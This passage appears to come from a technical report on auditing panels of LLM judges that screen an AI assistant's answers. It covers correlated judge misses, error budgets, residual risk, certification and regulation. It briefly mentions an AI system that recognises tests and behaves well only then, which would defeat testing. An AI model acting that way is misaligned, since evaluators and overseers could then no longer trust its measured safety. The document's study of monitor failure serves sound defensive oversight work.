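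The two models also give different estimates of the value of extra judges. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) compares them for AI auditors with a miss rate of 10% and a pairwise correlation of about 0.44. Under the beta-factor model, all three auditors on a panel miss the same 4.65% of faults, and a panel of nine still misses 4.64%, because the model assumes that some faults defeat every auditor. If faults vary smoothly in difficulty, the figures are 3.20% and 0.94%. The models give the same results for one and two auditors, so only panels of three or more can distinguish them.

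Ghanem and Al-Bander convert the result of Kohli's panel into a $\beta$ of about 0.46. The safety standard IEC 61508 gives a range of 0.005 to 0.05 for programmable electronics of diverse design. The comparison suggests that judges from different developers are much less independent than engineers expect diverse equipment to be. However, 0.46 is the highest value compatible with the pairwise correlation, and the calculation assumes a miss rate of 10%, while Kohli's judges erred on about a third of items.

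More detailed models drop the assumption that a shared cause always makes every component fail. PTC's *Common Cause Failure Models*, a manual for reliability software, describes an alpha model that assigns separate probabilities to exactly two and exactly three components failing together. The audit table above contains the counts needed to estimate these probabilities. Of the 57 unsafe answers that at least one judge missed, one judge missed 33 (58%), two missed 15 (26%) and all three missed 9 (16%). For a panel of three, this is another way to record the triple overlap. In a larger panel, such counts can replace a long list of judge combinations if the judges are similar enough to treat as interchangeable.

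Engineers also have to decide which components belong in the same group. Guidance discussed by the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, groups components that are similar in mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. For judges, the equivalents would be the task, the developer, the instructions and the software that runs the judges. Kohli's panel showed that developer alone is a poor guide. Until measurements show otherwise, an auditor should put all the language-model judges in one group.

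### Variance from judges and instructions

An auditor may also want to know how much a score would change with a different judge or differently worded instructions. Messing's framework for this, Total Evaluation Error, borrows its name from survey research, where "total survey error" covers every stage that can distort a result. It splits the variance of an average score into parts and divides each part by the number of things averaged over. Leaving out temperature, repeated runs and some smaller terms, the variance is

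$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta)\approx\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{N}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}}{V}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}{M}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}\times\text{judge}}}{NM}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording}\times\text{judge}}}{VM}$$

with $N$ items, $V$ wordings and $M$ judges. The fourth term covers judges that disagree about particular items, and the fifth covers judges that react differently to a change of wording. More items reduce only the terms with $N$ in the denominator. With one judge and one wording, the others stay as large as they were.

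Wording had almost no effect by itself on the AILuminate answers, but its interaction with the choice of judge contributed 12.4% of the variance. Disagreement between judges about particular answers added 16.7%. These two terms and the judges' general differences in strictness together made up 73% of the variance. Messing reports that ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones in this test and in a test on political ideology, so the true uncertainty was two to three times what a tester would normally report.

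*CyclicJudge* (2026) reports an even larger share on MT-Bench, a test of chatbot conversations, where differences between judges accounted for more than 94% of the variance in scores under the benchmark's default design. These differences were also the largest component of the variance on MindEval, which simulates therapy sessions.

A tester can use a small pilot to estimate each term and project the standard error of other designs. For AILuminate, going from one judge and one wording to three of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. A design with five wordings and eight repetitions would raise the cost to 120 times the original and reduce the error by only another 5%.

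How much of this belongs in an error budget depends on whether the pipeline can change. If the judges and their instructions are fixed, the audit measures the errors of that combination. Adding the variance between judges would then overstate the uncertainty, and Messing notes that the intervals are too wide for a fixed panel. The variance matters when a result has to hold for other judges or wordings, for example because a vendor may replace a model. The framework can't detect a judge that favours one system under test, because it leaves out the interaction between systems and judges.

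### Errors outside the judges

Some unsafe behaviour may never appear in the test. Messing gives the example of a toxicity benchmark that contains no coded hate speech, so its results would be precise but incomplete. No analysis of the judges' verdicts can reveal this gap.

An auditor with a random sample of live answers can estimate the share of unsafe answers that belong to failure types missing from the sample. Under a rule that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, this share is roughly the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the number of unsafe answers in the sample. If experts sort 300 unsafe answers by type of failure and three types appear only once, about 1% of unsafe answers belong to unseen types. A cautious auditor counts all of these as missed in the error budget. The rule doesn't work for prompts that testers have written, because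 those prompts are a poor guide to what users will ask.

Judges also sometimes return output that the software can't read. This happened in fewer than 0.1% of Kohli's verdicts, but 21 of the 28 cases came from one model. Kohli replaced them with random labels, which is harmless at that rate but would hide a problem if failures were common. In one of Messing's tests, a prompt didn't ask for a single-letter answer, so many answers were cut off. Scoring these as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%.

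How the software handles a missing verdict is important in a safety pipeline. Suppose an outage or a length limit prevents all three judges from returning a verdict on 0.5% of answers. If the software passes those answers, ten unsafe ones get through each month, a tenth of the whole budget. Flagging them instead stops all ten but sends reviewers about 420 more acceptable answers.

The software that combines the verdicts can also fail. If it passes a share $v$ of unsafe answers regardless of the verdicts, the system miss rate is $v+(1-v)\,m$, where $m$ is the miss rate of the combined judges. This rate can't fall below $v$, however many judges there are. In the chemical-hazard study, a combining step that failed 5% of the time would have removed most of the advantage of voting over using the second-best model.

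Human reviewers' errors also add to the system's error. If the judges miss a share $m$ of unsafe answers and reviewers wrongly release a share $r$ of the unsafe answers that the judges flagged, the system misses a share $m+(1-m)\,r$ of all unsafe answers. The auditor should measure $r$ on flagged answers, because reviewers may be more willing to release an answer that only one judge flagged. In the audit table, 15 of the 291 caught answers had a single flag. If reviewers released a fifth of those and none of the others, $r$ would be 3 / 291, or about 1%.

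A judge's miss rate can change a lot depending on whether a referral to a human counts as a catch. One of Yang's judges passed 8 of the 560 dangerous actions and referred another 47 for review. Its miss rate is 1.4% if reviewers stop every referred action and 9.8% if the referred actions all go through unreviewed. If reviewers let a tenth of them through, the rate is (8 + 4.7) / 560, or about 2.3%.

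### Sampling uncertainty in the total

Every measured line of the budget comes from a limited sample, so the total is uncertain too. The bootstrap, which can give a range for phi, can also give one for the total without a separate formula for each combining rule. The auditor redraws the audit set thousands of times, keeping each answer's expert label and all its verdicts together to preserve the overlaps between judges. The auditor then applies the combining rule to each redrawn set and reports the middle 95% of the totals.

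The sampling unit is the independent task, which may contain several answers. Tunctürk and colleagues ran each of nine substances ten times through each of three models, so their 267 usable calls covered only nine tasks. Treating every call as independent gave a calculated failure range of 3.6% to 6.2%. Treating each substance as one case widened the range to 4.8% to 40.7%. An auditor who asks the same question 30 times learns how consistent the pipeline is on that question, but little about other questions.

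The bootstrap is unreliable when joint misses are very rare. If the audit set contains only two, about 14% of the redrawn sets contain none. If it contains none, every redrawn set gives a joint miss rate of zero, and the auditor should instead use the upper bound from the rule of three. The bootstrap also doesn't account for judges outside the panel or failures outside the audit set.

### The filled-in budget

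Suppose the developer of the medical-advice assistant chooses the any-flag rule, sends flagged answers to reviewers and treats missing verdicts as flags. In a blind check, reviewers wrongly released 2 of 200 unsafe answers that the judges had flagged. The auditor allows for 1% of the 2,000 unsafe answers being unseen kinds of failure and counts all of them as missed, which leaves 1,980 for the judges. The judges miss 3% of these, or about 59, and flag the other 1,921. The reviewers then release 1% of the flagged answers, or about 19.

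The total of 99 is just below the limit of 100, but redrawing both the audit set and the reviewer check gives a range of about 55 to 150, so the audit hasn't shown that the pipeline meets its limit. More labels would narrow the range but would probably leave its centre near 100, so the developer also has to reduce one of the errors. The largest part of the total is the 59 answers that all three judges miss, and the dose-lookup program suggested earlier might catch some of them.

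| Source of error | Basis | Unsafe answers missed a month | Acceptable answers sent to reviewers a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of failure absent from the audit set | Allowance of 1%, all counted as missed | 20 | Not estimated |
| Errors of the three judges | 9 joint misses in 300 unsafe answers; false alarms assumed independent | 59 | 14,000 |
| Missing verdicts | 0.5% of answers, treated as flags | 0 | 420 |
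| Reviewers' wrong releases | 2 of 200 flagged unsafe answers | 19 | None added |
| Mistaken expert labels | Second experts confirmed the nine joint misses | 0 | Not estimated |
| Changes of judge or instructions | None allowed without a new audit | 0 | 0 |
| Total | Sum of the unrounded lines | 99 (4.9%) | About 14,400 |
| 95% range of the total | Bootstrap, with the 1% allowance held fixed | 55 to 150 (2.8% to 7.4%) | Not estimated |
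| Limit | Set by the people who decide on deployment | 100 (5%) | None set |

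## Residual risk and how to record it

Residual risk is the harm, both expected and worst plausible, that remains when the pipeline and all other safeguards work as measured.

Under majority vote, the beta-binomial model estimated a system miss rate of 8.1%, so about 163 of the medical-advice assistant's 2,000 unsafe answers a month would reach users, against a limit of 100. The any-flag rule with human reviewers lowered that number to about 99. Neither figure is weighted by severity, so an answer that recommends a second painkiller an hour too early counts as much as one that recommends a fatal dose.

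System error is a rate, so it doesn't change when traffic doubles, but residual risk doubles because twice as many people receive unsafe answers. Statistical uncertainty describes how well the auditor knows the rate. More labels would narrow the range of 55 to 150 around the estimate of 99 unsafe answers, but the same answers would still reach users.

No estimate of residual risk includes unknown failure modes. The error budget allows for 20 unsafe answers a month of kinds missing from the audit set, but that allowance is based on current traffic. It can't cover a danger that arises later, such as a new drug that the assistant confuses with an old one. The auditor can only list such conditions as untested.

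### Adding severity

ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), the international standard better known as ISO 14971, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. For an assistant whose unsafe answers fall into severity classes $c$, the expected harm is

$$R=\sum_c U_c\,m_c\,h_c\,s_c$$

Here $U_c$ is the number of unsafe answers in the class, $m_c$ the share that the whole pipeline misses, $h_c$ the chance that a released answer leads to harm, and $s_c$ the weight given to that harm. Suppose that 2% of released answers cause harm, because the user follows the advice and nobody else notices the mistake:

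| Worst likely result | Unsafe answers a month | Share missed | Released | Cases of harm | Severity weight | Weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief discomfort | 1,700 | 4% | 68 | 1.36 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Hospital treatment | 280 | 7.5% | 21 | 0.42 | 20 | 8.4 |
| Death | 20 | 50% | 10 | 0.20 | 1,000 | 200 |
| All | 2,000 | Just under 5% | 99 | 1.98 | | 210 |

The pipeline meets its limit of 100 released answers, but it lets through half of the potentially fatal ones, enough to cause about one death every five months. These answers make up 1% of the unsafe answers but 95% of the weighted harm. The weights are value judgments, so the people who decide on deployment should set them before they see the results. The conclusion here doesn't depend much on the exact weight, since fatal answers would still make up two thirds of the weighted harm if a death had a weight of only 100.

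An ordinary audit set would probably not reveal this problem. Among 300 randomly chosen unsafe answers, only about three would be potentially fatal. If the pipeline caught all three, it could still be missing as many as 63% of them in general use. To show at 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5%, the auditor needs a sample of 59 potentially fatal answers, and the pipeline must catch them all. The assistant produces only 20 a month, so the auditor has to find more among older answers or write test cases, which may be easier or harder than real ones.

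The worst plausible harm can be far above the expected harm because unsafe answers can occur in clusters. Suppose a manufacturer changes the strength of a drug, and the assistant gives the old dose to all 300 users who ask about it that month. If every judge has learned the same outdated dose, all 300 answers pass, and if each has a 2% chance of causing harm, six people could die.

### Letting judges decide only the clear cases

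The main way to lower residual risk is to use the automated judges only where they are reliable and send the remaining answers to people. Which answers go to people can depend on how severe a mistake would be or on the judge's confidence.

Suppose the developer sends every answer about the dose of a high-risk drug to a pharmacist. That is 1,000 answers a month, or 50 hours of reading at three minutes each. If nine of the ten potentially fatal answers that used to get through are in this group, and the pharmacist misses 5% of them, the number that get through falls from 10 to about 1.5. The system miss rate falls only to about 4.5%, but the weighted harm falls by about four fifths.

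Relying on the judge's confidence requires evidence that confident verdicts are usually right. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, study this for judges that decide whether an AI agent has completed a task. The judge gives each attempt a score between 0 and 1. Software rejects attempts with low scores, accepts those with high scores, and leaves the rest to a person. A certificate guarantees, with 95% confidence, that the error rate among the automatic decisions stays below a chosen limit.

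The usual certificate is the Clopper–Pearson bound, an exact binomial upper bound on the error rate. It treats attempts as independent, but attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. In one collection of simple web tasks, 512 attempts at 32 tasks gave only about as much information as 39 independent attempts.

On that collection, with a limit of 20%, the usual certificate allowed a judge to reject 98% of the attempts automatically. When Gan and colleagues redrew the 32 tasks 3,000 times, the error rate exceeded the limit in 17.5% of the redrawn sets, though the certificate was supposed to keep that share to 5% at most. A high rejection rate was also easy to reach, because only 16% of the attempts had succeeded, so a rule that rejected every attempt would have had an error rate of 16%, still within the limit.

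### A certificate that resamples tasks

Gan and colleagues propose a replacement that redraws whole tasks instead of single attempts. For automatic rejections it works like this:

1. Divide the labelled tasks into one group for choosing the threshold and another for a final check, with no task in both.
2. Fix 40 candidate thresholds in advance, at evenly spaced points in the ranking of the judge's scores.
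3. For each threshold $t$ and each task $g$, count the attempts $n_g(t)$ that the judge would reject and the number $k_g(t)$ of those that had really succeeded.
4. Draw as many tasks as the first group contains, with replacement, and keep all the attempts at a task together. Calculate the error rate of this redrawn set $B_b$, and repeat the draw hundreds of times:

$$\widehat{\text{err}}_b(t)=\frac{\sum_{g\in B_b}k_g(t)}{\sum_{g\in B_b}n_g(t)}$$

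5. Certify the threshold if the error rate stays within the limit in all but about one in 800 redrawn sets. This is the permitted 5% divided by 40, which guards against one of the 40 thresholds passing by luck.
6. Use the certified threshold that lets the judge decide the most attempts. If no threshold passes, people read everything.
7. Measure the error rate once on the tasks kept for the final check.

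With a limit of 10%, a small judge trained for the purpose could reject 29.7% of attempts in a set of tool-use dialogues and 58.5% in a set of tasks on realistic websites. In the final check, about 1% of its rejections were wrong in the dialogues and about 3% in the web tasks. If a person needs six minutes to read each attempt, the judge would save about 30 of every 100 hours of reading on the dialogues and 59 on the web tasks. The best large commercial model could reject more of the web attempts, 70.4%, but could not decide any of the dialogue attempts. Rescaling its scores would not have helped, because the certificate depends only on how the judge ranks the attempts.

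These figures aren't directly comparable with the 98%, which came from other tasks and a looser limit of 20%. On those tasks and at that limit, the same judge could reject 98% under the usual certificate and 86% under the new one.

The new certificate is approximate and becomes more accurate with more tasks. In simulations with 20 to 500 tasks, the true error rate exceeded the limit in at most 1% of trials. Two methods with exact guarantees for clustered data certified nothing in any of the seven collections. But the 17.5% figure overstates the case against the usual certificate. Its guarantee also held in the simulations, including three that Gan and colleagues designed to make it fail, and it clearly failed only for one judge on one collection.

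A more serious limitation for a safety pipeline is that the certificates rarely let a judge accept attempts automatically. Wrongly accepting a failure resembles a miss, while wrongly rejecting a success resembles a false alarm. With a 10% limit, no judge could accept any attempts automatically in any collection, and with a 20% limit, automatic acceptance was possible only for the tool-use dialogues. The certificates therefore mostly save people from reading failures.

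The limit also needs to be chosen carefully when unsafe answers are rare. If the medical-advice assistant released every answer unread, 2% of the releases would be unsafe, well within a 10% limit. Releasing at most 100 unsafe answers among roughly 98,000 requires a limit of about 0.1%. Even if the judge made no mistakes in the audit, the auditor would need about 3,000 independent labelled releases to support that limit. If the answers clustered as strongly as the simple web tasks, the auditor would need about 39,000.

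### Judges that abstain

A judge can also retry a case before handing it to a person. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) let a judge search the web when its confidence in a factual verdict is below a threshold. If its confidence is still too low after the search, the judge abstains. On a set of questions that people had typed into a search engine, with an error limit of 20%, searching raised the share of answers that one small judge could decide from 7% to 82%.

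Under stricter limits, the judges decided far fewer cases. With a limit of 5%, no combination of judge, answering model and question set had more than 21% of its cases decided, and for most the share was close to zero. The reference labels in the main tests came from another language model that compared each answer with a known correct one, so the limit applies to disagreement with that model, not with experts. The proof also assumes thresholds fixed in advance, while the main procedure searches for the pair that decides the most cases. Badshah and colleagues report a stricter variant that corrects for the search.

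Confidence can also be a poor guide when a judge has many options. In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had judges pick the response that people preferred, then measured how often a higher confidence threshold went with lower agreement with people. A score of 0 means perfect ordering, and about 0.5 means random ordering. For one large judge choosing among summaries, the score rose from 0.14 with five candidates to 0.34 with 20.

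Their solution is to have the judge draw up a shortlist that very likely contains the preferred response, then choose from it only if one candidate is clearly ahead. If the shortlist omits the preferred response at most 10% of the time and the choice from the shortlist is wrong at most 10% of the time, the judge should agree with people on at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the cases it decides. This guarantee assumes that the shortlist gets more reliable as confidence rises, which held in their tests. The problem doesn't affect a judge that only flags or passes an answer, because it has just two options, but it may affect one that sorts answers into a dozen hazard types.

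### When every judge wrongly agrees

Many pipelines send an answer to a person when the judges disagree. This can't catch an unsafe answer that every judge passes, which *JuryProbe* calls false consensus. Its panel of three small language models checked false claims without any reference text. The judges' misses were correlated, with an average phi of 0.40 for claims with an altered number and 0.37 for claims with an altered name.

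Among the false claims that a stronger model could recognise, the three judges unanimously accepted 15.9% of those with altered numbers, which is 3.1 times the share that independent errors would have produced. They unanimously accepted 3.1% of those with altered names, or 18.1 times the share expected from independent errors. An auditor who reported only the multiples would wrongly rank altered names as the greater risk, even though the judges accepted altered numbers more often.

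*JuryProbe* then compared ways of choosing which claims to check against a reference text. When only the claims that the judges disagreed on were checked, the panel still accepted 20.1% of the false claims with altered numbers and 3.5% of those with altered names. These were exactly the claims that all three judges had accepted. When every claim that a majority accepted was checked, both figures fell to zero, and the panel accepted as many true claims as before.

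The zeros are a best case, because each reference text directly contradicted the altered claim. Another test used scientific claims and a simple search tool that often failed to find the right evidence. False acceptances fell from 21% to about 2%, but the share of true claims accepted also fell, from 60% to about 30%.

The method turns on the check only if phi and the excess of unanimous mistakes both reach their thresholds. *JuryProbe* offers no formal guarantee that a panel below these thresholds is safe, and the only panel that consistently stayed below them was judging artificial, self-contradictory claims. For severe harms, an auditor should therefore recommend checking every answer the judges pass, whatever the judges' measured correlation. In the running example, the dose-lookup program could check every passed answer that mentions a drug.

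### False precision about rare catastrophes

A figure such as 0.2 deaths a month looks far more exact than it is. If the audit set held only three potentially fatal answers, all of them caught, the share missed could still be as high as 63%. The 2% chance that a released answer causes harm was only an assumption, and the true chance might be 0.5% or 10%. Given both ranges, the estimate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 1.3 deaths a month. One can reasonably object that reporting a single number obscures this uncertainty and gives decision-makers a false sense of control.

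More testing helps, but the amount required grows quickly as the tolerated rate falls. Turned around, the rule of three gives the number $n$ of independent failure-free trials that support a failure rate of at most $p$ at 95% confidence:

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
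| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million |

If testing finds one failure, the number of trials needed to support a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000 rises to about 4,700. The calculation also assumes that the judge detects every failure. If the judge misses half of the failures and flags nothing in 3,000 trials, the result supports only a rate of at most 1 in 500.

A clean test can also be weak evidence that one system is safer than another. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares failure rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000. A tester who thinks both equally likely and then sees 520 prompts without a failure should lower the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to about 44%. The tester would need about 4,600 clean trials to shift the odds by a factor of ten. With at most 100,000 trials, a clean result can't halve the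 odds of the higher rate if that rate is below about 1 in 70,000 and the other is half as large.

The same calculation shows that testing is more informative when failures are common. If the two candidate failure rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, 520 prompts without a failure shift the odds toward the lower rate by a factor of nearly 14. The objection therefore applies to rare failures, not to safety testing in general.

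An audit can report an upper bound on the failure rate instead of a single estimate. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose that a public authority set the acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it covers. A statistical test then determines whether the upper bound on the system's failure rate is below that probability. Their model is aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail with a probability of at most $10^{-9}$ per hour. Demonstrating that rate by counting failures alone would take about 3 billion failure-free hours.

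Levy and Perl's method needs fewer trials because it also uses near misses. It makes many small random changes to an input, records the system's highest confidence in any wrong answer each time, and fits a normal distribution to these values. The tail of the distribution gives the probability of a failure, even if none occurred in the test. This estimate depends on the shape of the tail, and Levy and Perl acknowledge that the values don't always follow a normal distribution. The method also excludes deliberate attacks.

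Another reply is to combine test results with earlier evidence but assume the worst about whatever that evidence leaves open. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) lists this approach, conservative Bayesian inference, among the methods most often used to estimate the failure rates of self-driving cars. Suppose that before testing an assessor is confident to degree $w$ that the failure rate is at most $\varepsilon$. After $n$ failure-free trials, the confidence that the rate is at most $b$ is at least

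$$\frac{w\,(1-\varepsilon)^n}{w\,(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-w)\,(1-b)^n}$$

The formula assumes that the rate is either exactly $\varepsilon$ or just above $b$, which is the least favourable case. If the assessor starts 90% confident that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000, then 830 failure-free trials give 95% confidence that it is at most 1 in 1,000. An assessor who starts only 50% confident needs about 3,270 failure-free trials, slightly more than the simple calculation requires. The reduction in trials comes entirely from the initial confidence, so the auditor has to justify that confidence with evidence such as results from a very similar earlier system.

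Testers can also look for failures deliberately. Kaur considers a search that would find a failure in 90% of dangerous systems and 10% of safe ones, and shows that one search that finds nothing provides as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts without a failure do when distinguishing a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 2,000. The search's success rates are illustrative. Nobody knows the rates for real catastrophes, because testers have few dangerous systems on which to measure a search method. The search would also fail against a system that recognises the test and behaves well only then.

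If none of these replies has good evidence behind it, the auditor should refuse to certify the rate. Kaur likewise argues that, for such rare harms, developers should rely on other kinds of evidence and stop asking for larger benchmarks. The developer could still deploy the assistant but block it from giving doses for the most dangerous drugs, which would remove most of the risk without anyone having to measure it.

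### What the record should contain

The audit record should let another auditor recalculate every figure, and let the person who accepts the risk see which figures are measurements and which are assumptions. For the medical-advice assistant, it might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision and tolerance | Public release at 100,000 answers a month; at most 100 unsafe answers may reach users |
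| Pipeline version | Versions and instructions of the assistant and the three judges; any flag blocks; missing verdicts count as flags |
| Source of the labels | Two clinicians who didn't see the judges' verdicts, with a third for disagreements; selection probabilities on file |
| Error of each judge | 30 misses in 300 unsafe answers (10%, range 7.1% to 13.9%); 50 false alarms in 1,000 acceptable answers (5%, range 3.8% to 6.5%) |
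| Shared misses | Each pair missed 14 of the same 300 answers (phi 0.41, range 0.24 to 0.58); all three missed 9 |
| System error | 99 unsafe answers released a month (range 55 to 150), if unseen kinds of failure make up 1% and the pipeline misses them all |
| Residual risk | 0.2 deaths a month expected; six in a month if every judge shares an outdated dose; the 2% chance of harm is an assumption |
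| Untested conditions | Languages other than English, questions about children, photographs of medicines, deliberate attacks |
| Acceptance | Name and role of the person responsible, date, reasons and conditions |
| Events that void the audit | Listed in advance, with an expiry date |

This record doesn't support an unconditional release, because the range for unsafe released answers extends well above 100 a month. The responsible person could refuse, ask for more evidence, or allow a smaller release with a pharmacist checking high-risk drugs. At half the traffic, the same error rates would give about 50 unsafe answers a month, with a range of about 28 to 75. The auditor supplies the evidence, but someone with the authority to stop the release should accept the risk and sign for the untested conditions as well as the numbers.

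Events that void the audit should include a new version of the assistant or a judge, a change in the instructions or the combining rule, and any training of the assistant on the judges' verdicts. A serious incident of a kind missing from the audit set should also void it. Changes in traffic need a measurable trigger that monitoring after release can detect, such as a rise in the share of long answers or a new language.

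*JuryProbe* shows that an old result can become useless when the false claims change. Its rule classed the panel as low-risk on the self-contradictory claims in all ten tests. When all the false claims were replaced with ones containing altered numbers, the panel accepted 42.9% of the new claims. When only a tenth were replaced, repeating the measurement with new labels exposed the problem in nine of ten tests for altered numbers but only three of ten for altered names, so one clean recheck doesn't rule out a change.

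Some changes leave the audit results valid. When Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches three months later, many of the top results had changed, but the error rate stayed within every limit they tested. For changes like this, the auditor can specify in the record that a small retest is required instead of a full audit. The auditor should decide which changes qualify before anyone has an interest in avoiding the full audit.

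### Residual risk in ISO 14971 and the EU AI Act

ISO 14971 and the EU AI Act both require someone to judge whether the residual risk is acceptable, but neither gives a number. ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but lets them choose the level. *Article 9* of the Act requires only that the risk "is judged to be acceptable".

| | ISO 14971 | Article 9 |
|---|---|---|
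| Applies to | Medical devices, including software | High-risk AI systems |
| Residual risk to evaluate | Each risk, then all of them together | Each hazard, then the system overall |
| Criteria for acceptance | Set in the risk management plan | Not specified |
| Benefits | Weighed against the overall residual risk | Not mentioned |
| Testing | Checks that the safeguards work | Uses metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand |
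| Review | Continues after production | Continues throughout the system's life |

BSI's *Overall residual risk and the new ISO 14971*, a guide from the British standards body, warns that several small risks can add up to an unexpectedly large one. Its example is a single safeguard that controls two separate risks, so that one failure exposes people to both. A panel of judges is such a safeguard because it screens for wrong doses, missed emergencies and every other hazard at once, which is why the requirement to evaluate risks together matters for AI pipelines.

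BSI explains that under ISO 14971, if the overall residual risk is unacceptable, the manufacturer must add safeguards, change the device or restrict its use, for example by excluding vulnerable patients, and must abandon the device if that doesn't work. The manufacturer must also tell users about significant residual risks so that they can decide whether to use the device. For the assistant, this would mean publishing the expected number of unsafe answers, not just a general warning that AI can make mistakes.

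Article 9 is stricter about testing, because developers have to define their probabilistic thresholds in advance. This prevents a developer from measuring an 8% miss rate and then declaring 10% acceptable. But it doesn't require any particular level of confidence that the system meets the threshold. If the threshold were below 100, the any-flag pipeline would pass on its estimate of 99 but fail if its whole range, which goes up to 150, had to meet it. The article also covers only risks that design, development or technical information can reasonably reduce, so an audit record may have to list risks that the article doesn't cover.

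Article 9 lets companies subject to both sets of rules combine the steps it requires with risk management under other EU law. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the rules for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one of the harmonised standards meant to support these rules. It covers quality management, so developers still have no harmonised standard for choosing the thresholds.

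## How the procedure compares with existing audit practice

Regulators, standards bodies and outside auditors already have ways of checking AI systems and other models, but none of the practices compared here requires all four steps of an error audit. The steps are to measure judge error against experts, estimate the errors that judges share, compute the system error, and record the residual risk for someone to accept.

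The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, is US bank supervisors' guidance on checking financial models. NIST has three relevant documents, AI 800-2, AI 800-3 and AI 200-2. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, issued its best-practice document in July 2026. The EU also has a code of practice for general-purpose AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for the companies that build the most capable models. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates such models, has reviewed several risk reports by Anthropic, the developer of Claude.

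| Practice | Judge error against experts | Shared error | System error | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve, SR 26-2 | Recommends comparing models with real outcomes, but excludes generative AI | Recommends considering shared assumptions and data | No calculation | Recommends communicating limitations; no formal acceptance |
| NIST, AI 800-2, 800-3 and 200-2 | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
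| International Network, best practice | Recommended, with human judgements | Optional check of agreement between judges | No calculation | Outside its scope |
| EU Code, Appendix 3 | Implied | Not specified | Not specified | In another part of the Code |
| Brundage and colleagues, assurance levels | Not specified | Not specified | No single figure | Auditors state conclusions and assumptions |
| METR, reviews of Anthropic's reports | Assesses in words how sensitive the tests are | Considers whether models recognise tests | Overall risk in words | Anthropic assesses the risk and METR reviews the assessment |

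### Guidance for banks

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan and how much money to hold against losses. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on such models, SR 11-7, with SR 26-2. The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The nearest thing in SR 26-2 to expert labels is outcomes analysis, in which a bank compares a model's output with what later happened. If a model predicted that 3% of borrowers would default and 5% did, the bank knows the prediction was two percentage points too low. An auditor of AI judges usually has to ask experts to label answers, because otherwise nobody may ever find out that an answer the judges passed was unsafe. Banks still face a form of verification bias, since they never learn whether the applicants they turned down would have repaid.

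SR 26-2 recommends assessing models together as well as individually, and it lists "reliance on common assumptions, data, or methodologies" as a source of aggregate risk. Correlated errors among judges are a risk of this kind. But SR 26-2 does not provide a measure of this dependence or a method for calculating the combined error.

The agencies warn that substantial risk can remain even after rigorous validation. They advise that anyone using a model's output should understand the model's limitations, monitor its performance and draw on other information. They also recommend "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people with enough expertise, independence and standing to get changes made. An AI auditor needs the same standing, because finding an 8% miss rate may change nothing if the auditor has no way to delay the release.

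The Federal Reserve and the other agencies leave generative and agentic AI out of the guidance because they consider it novel and rapidly evolving. Banks must choose controls for such tools under their own risk management practices. The guidance covers other AI models, but not software that only applies fixed rules. If a bank combined a language model, a trained fraud classifier and a lookup program in a panel of judges, the guidance would cover only the classifier, and not the errors the judges share.

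SR 26-2 is also unenforceable. Supervisors will not criticise a bank for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency announced the same guidance to national banks in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), and wrote there that the agencies planned to ask for information on how banks use generative and agentic AI.

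### NIST's three documents

NIST released a draft of AI 800-2, on automated benchmark tests of language models, in January 2026. The International Network was still linking to that draft in July. The draft sets out voluntary practices for choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

AI 800-3 is a finished publication from February 2026 about the uncertainty of benchmark scores. In it, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, separate two quantities that testers often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the particular questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all similar questions. With $n$ questions, each asked $r$ times, the variances of a simple average are

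$$\operatorname{Var}_{\text{benchmark}}=\frac{\sigma_w^2}{nr},\qquad \operatorname{Var}_{\text{generalized}}=\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{nr}$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between questions and $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance between repeated answers to the same question. Suppose a model scores 83% on 200 questions, with $\sigma_b^2=0.10$ and $\sigma_w^2=0.041$. If the tester asks each question once, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points for benchmark accuracy and 2.7 for generalized accuracy. Asking each question ten times reduces the first to 0.5 points but the second only to 2.3, because the test still contains just 200 questions. Two models can therefore differ clearly on a benchmark without good evidence that they would differ on similar questions.

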